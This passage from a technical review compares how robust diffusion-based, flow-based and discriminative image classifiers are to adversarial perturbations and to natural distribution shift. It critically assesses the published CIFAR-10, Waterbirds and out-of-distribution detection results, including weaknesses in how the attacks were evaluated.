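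Zimmermann and colleagues compare this with the best adversarially trained model of the time. Their table lists that model at 82.32% under L-infinity and 66.56% under L2, but the two figures look swapped. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports 63.3% under L-infinity and 81.1% under L2 for related models, each trained for the norm it was tested under.

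This classifier passes the blending test that Fetaya and colleagues' Glow failed, so high densities between images can't explain its weakness. Zimmermann and colleagues offer two other explanations for why the success on MNIST didn't carry over. The first is that Euclidean distance measures similarity reasonably well for digits but badly for photographs. The second is that Schott and colleagues' model had a latent code with few dimensions, whereas the diffusion model's z has as many as the image.

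### Scoring classes by denoising error

Chen and colleagues also built a classifier from a diffusion model, but without computing the exact density. They score each class in three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise of a known strength to the image.
2. Have the network predict the noise, with class y as an input.
3. Measure the squared error of the prediction and average it over many noise strengths.

The class with the lowest error wins. This works because the training loss of a diffusion model is a bound on the log-likelihood:

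log p(x | y) ≥ −E[ w_t ‖predicted noise − actual noise‖² ] + C

where w_t is a weight for each noise strength and C is a small constant. A network trained on all ten classes will remove noise from a picture of a ship more accurately when it also receives the label "ship" than when it receives "frog".

Before classifying an image, they also take five gradient steps to raise its overall likelihood under the diffusion model, changing the image by up to 8 brightness levels. They hope this undoes the perturbation.

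The table gives accuracies in per cent on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The L-infinity and L2 budgets are the same as for the score-based classifier. The warping attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. JEM is a classifier built on an energy-based model.

| Model | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, adversarially trained for L-infinity | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 2.9 |
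| Discriminative, adversarially trained for L2 | 95.9 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 5.1 |
| JEM | 92.9 | 8.2 | 26.4 | 0.1 |
| Score-based classifier | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 | 93.6 |
| Likelihood step, then discriminative | 87.9 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 87.5 |
| Likelihood step, then diffusion classifier | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 |

The plain diffusion classifier is far more robust than the score-based one, though both get their densities from class-conditional diffusion models. A plausible reason is that the plain classifier averages the error over many noisy copies of the image, which smooths the score, whereas the score-based one follows a single path of the probability flow equation. The result is also evidence against the idea that a generative classifier needs a short code to be robust, because the plain diffusion classifier has none.

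Most of the L-infinity robustness comes from the likelihood step. The diffusion classifier alone gets 35.9% accuracy, while the likelihood step followed by a discriminative classifier gets 71.7%, only four points below the full system. The diffusion model is therefore useful here mainly for repairing images rather than classifying them.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a perfect diffusion model would be completely robust. They derive the best possible denoiser for a finite set of labelled images and find that the resulting classifier has 100% robust accuracy. But this set includes the test images. The classifier effectively looks up the nearest stored images, and the one nearest to a slightly perturbed test image will almost always be the original, with its correct label. The result is therefore very little evidence that the classifier would be robust on new images.

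### How far to trust the diffusion results

The 75.7% comes from an attack with approximate gradients. An exact gradient through the likelihood step needs second derivatives and a lot of memory, so Chen and colleagues could compute it only for a version with one step instead of five. For the five-step version, the attacker computes gradients as if the likelihood step left the image unchanged.

They defend this by showing that the two methods give similar results on the one-step version, where the exact gradient left 69.5% and the approximation left 69.9%. But the approximation could easily be less accurate when it ignores five steps instead of one. And 69.5% is slightly below the adversarially trained model's 70.9%, so the only version attacked with exact gradients through the likelihood step doesn't beat that model.

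Another concern is the randomness in the likelihood procedure, where each gradient step uses one randomly chosen noise strength. Chen and colleagues introduced this to save time and were surprised to find that it greatly improved robustness. They think the randomness helps the procedure escape bad local optima. That may be right, but randomness that makes an attacker's gradients noisy would produce the same improvement. They measured much less variation in their system's gradients than in those of the image-repair defence DiffPure.

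Yuezhang and Wei have since shown how large this effect can be for defences that repair images with diffusion models. When they fixed the random numbers during both the attack and the evaluation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. The likelihood step also repairs images, so it needs the same test. A limited search found no evaluation of diffusion classifiers themselves from 2025 or 2026 that includes this test.

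AutoAttack, which Chen and colleagues used for most of their results, may also be too weak here. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion-based defences, and one in which projected gradient descent averaged over the defence's randomness was a more effective attack.

The near-perfect scores against warping look suspicious for a similar reason. The attack succeeded on at most two of the 512 images for each of the last three systems in the table. One of those systems uses a discriminative classifier, and the likelihood step can change pixels by at most 8 levels. A test with a different warping attack would be useful.

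The amount of computation required makes these comparisons harder to settle. *ADBM* (2024) estimates that the full system takes several hundred times as much computation per image as its own repair method. Attacks must run the classifier many times, so researchers test few images. *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that most diffusion-based defences are evaluated on a random subset of the test set. With 512 images, the lead of 4.8 points over the adversarially trained model amounts to about 24 images. That model dates from 2023, so it may no longer be the best discriminative classifier.

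### Guarantees instead of attacks

A mathematical guarantee of robustness doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks used in testing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that the class probabilities of a diffusion classifier can change only at a limited rate as the image changes. Because the denoising error is averaged over Gaussian noise, this limit doesn't depend on how sharply the network's output changes with its input. But the bound is loose, since the largest L2 distance it could guarantee is 0.39. The average in practice was 0.156, or about 0.7 brightness levels per pixel value.

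They got better guarantees from randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. The classifier labels many copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the most common label wins. If the winning class gets at least a share p_A of the votes and every other class at most p_B, no perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the corresponding number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.58.

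An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so the previous best method removed the noise with a diffusion model and then used a discriminative classifier. Chen and colleagues adapted the diffusion classifier to label the noisy images directly. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy at L2 distances of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 was 82.2%, 70.7% and 54.5%, an improvement of 4 to 6 points.

This is probably the best evidence on photographs that the generative form itself helps. Both methods use diffusion models and smoothing, and apart from a small chance of error in counting the votes, no future attack can invalidate the numbers. But the advantage is modest and doesn't extend to the L-infinity results. A change of 8 brightness levels in every value has an L2 length of 1.74, far beyond these distances.

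### Does the robustness come from the form or the training?

Mackowiak and colleagues' flows all classify by comparing class densities and differ only in their training loss. The extra robustness appears only when the loss gives enough weight to the image's density. The flows with β of 4 or more are still generative classifiers in form, but they hardly model images at all, scoring worse than the 8 bits per dimension of a uniform model.

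Training for density isn't enough to make a classifier robust either. The score-based classifier was trained purely by modelling images and had better densities than any of those flows, yet the attack fooled it every time.

Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, instead used adversarial training for both kinds of classifier. His generative one has ten networks, one per CIFAR-10 class. Each learns to tell clean images of its class from adversarially perturbed images of the other nine, and he interprets its output as an unnormalised log-density. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the results were close:

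| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generative, adversarially trained | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Discriminative, adversarially trained | 90.8% | 70.2% |

The two models were similar in total size. The generative classifier's advantage grew with larger perturbations, even though Yin had trained it with smaller ones (0.3 instead of 0.5).

The generative classifier's two-point lead may disappear under a stronger attack. Yin's attack on it raises the score of one wrong class at a time but doesn't try to lower the score of the correct class, which would also help the attacker. Yin also didn't use AutoAttack.

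It is also doubtful whether this classifier is generative. If the other classes' images were left unperturbed, the ideal output of each network would be

log p(x | class k) − log p(x | other classes)

A discriminative classifier needs only this ratio of two densities. The perturbations change the second term, but the basic point still holds. The experiment shows that adversarial training makes two fairly similar classifiers comparably robust.

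How a classifier is trained seems to affect its robustness more than whether it is generative or discriminative. Adversarial training raises a discriminative network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from almost zero to about 70%, and hybrid adversarial training had a similarly large effect on Glow's density. Switching from a discriminative to a generative classifier has not produced as large a gain on photographs when the attack uses exact gradients, except perhaps with the plain diffusion classifier, which reached 77% under L2 attack. A direct test would be to adversarially train a flow or diffusion classifier and a discriminative network of the same size with the same perturbation budget.

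The two approaches can also be combined. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports good robustness for classifiers that take their features from a diffusion model, without adversarial training.

### Natural changes in the data

Generative classifiers have a better record when the data change for reasons other than an attack. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) examines features that predict the label in the training data but not always elsewhere. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background. A discriminative classifier can label these pictures correctly from the background alone. Its loss on them then flattens out, so further training does little to make it learn about the birds. A generative classifier has to model the bird even when the background is enough to predict the label.

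The generative classifiers were diffusion models for images and an autoregressive language model for text, and all the models were trained from scratch. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Shifted" means either the group on which the model does worst, such as blond men in CelebA, or data from a new source, such as another hospital. For shifted data, the discriminative column gives the best result from four training methods, some of which aim to prevent shortcuts.

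| Dataset | Familiar, standard discriminative | Familiar, generative | Shifted, best discriminative | Shifted, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (text) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

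The generative classifier did best on all five shifted datasets, but the reasons vary. On the satellite images, it was more accurate than the standard network before the shift, and its accuracy fell further under the shift. On the comments, it scored 11 points lower on familiar data and 3 points higher on the worst group. On CelebA, it narrowly beat a discriminative method that balances the classes.

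Training from scratch prevents pretraining from confounding the comparison, but people usually start from a pretrained network, which may already have learned to recognise birds. The comparison would be more useful in practice if both kinds of classifier had the same pretraining. Li and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations, and they point out that in earlier work robustness to attacks has not carried over to natural shifts.

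Generative classifiers have shown little advantage on corrupted images, another kind of shift. On ImageNet photographs with blur, fog, noise and similar corruptions, Mackowiak and colleagues' flows had a mean corruption error between 83 and 99, compared with 78 for the ResNet (lower is better). The flows did give less confident predictions on these images.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Zimmermann and colleagues' diffusion-based classifier got 76.2% right, compared with 74.4% for the discriminative network. When the three kinds of noise were excluded from the corruptions, the discriminative network did better, with 80.2% against 75.7%. A diffusion model trains on noisy images, so its advantage on noise is expected.

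The density didn't reliably detect the corruptions either. With β = 1, the typicality test had an AUROC of at least 95% for each kind of noise but only 33% for snow. Mackowiak and colleagues found that this flow's features respond to areas only about 64 pixels wide in 224-by-224-pixel images, which is further evidence that a flow's likelihood depends mostly on local detail.

### Detectors built on discriminative networks

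Discriminative networks flag unfamiliar inputs much better than density-based detectors when the images are unperturbed, but attackers can fool them too. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) tested a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. He perturbed 128 unfamiliar images to make them look familiar to the detector, changing each pixel value by at most one brightness level.

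The Mahalanobis score uses a Gaussian fitted to the network's features for each class. It measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest Gaussian, scaled by the variance in each direction. The relative version subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text, and its score compares the image with the class names of both datasets.

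| Score | AUROC before | After, enlarged images | After, original size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 94.3% | 27.5% | – |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0% | 41.3% | 93.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1% | 71.8% | 90.1% |
| CLIP | 94.7% | below 10% | – |

The difference between the last two columns is important. The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the original 32 by 32 images have to be enlarged. In the main experiments the attacker perturbed the enlarged images, which have 144 times as many values. When Fort limited the perturbation to the original pixels, as is usual for CIFAR, most of the damage disappeared, though he tested this on only 32 images.

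These detectors are only partly discriminative. The Mahalanobis score is the exponent of a Gaussian density, so it is a density estimator applied to discriminative features, and the relative version is a likelihood ratio. The relative version's advantage was much smaller on house numbers, where the same attack on enlarged images lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 99.4% to 34.5% and the relative version's from 97.2% to 43.2%.

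Averaging the scores of two networks helped somewhat. With the relative score and images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, the AUROC after the attack was 78.6% for the pair, compared with 69.8% and 68.5% for the individual networks.

Nobody seems to have attacked a flow's density and a discriminative detector on the same images with the same budget. The nearest comparison favours the discriminative features. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution one, the Mahalanobis score keeps an AUROC of 93% under Fort's attack at the original image size, while Glow's likelihood gets 58% without any attack. However, Fort's attack had a budget of only one brightness level, whereas attacks on CIFAR classifiers usually allow eight.
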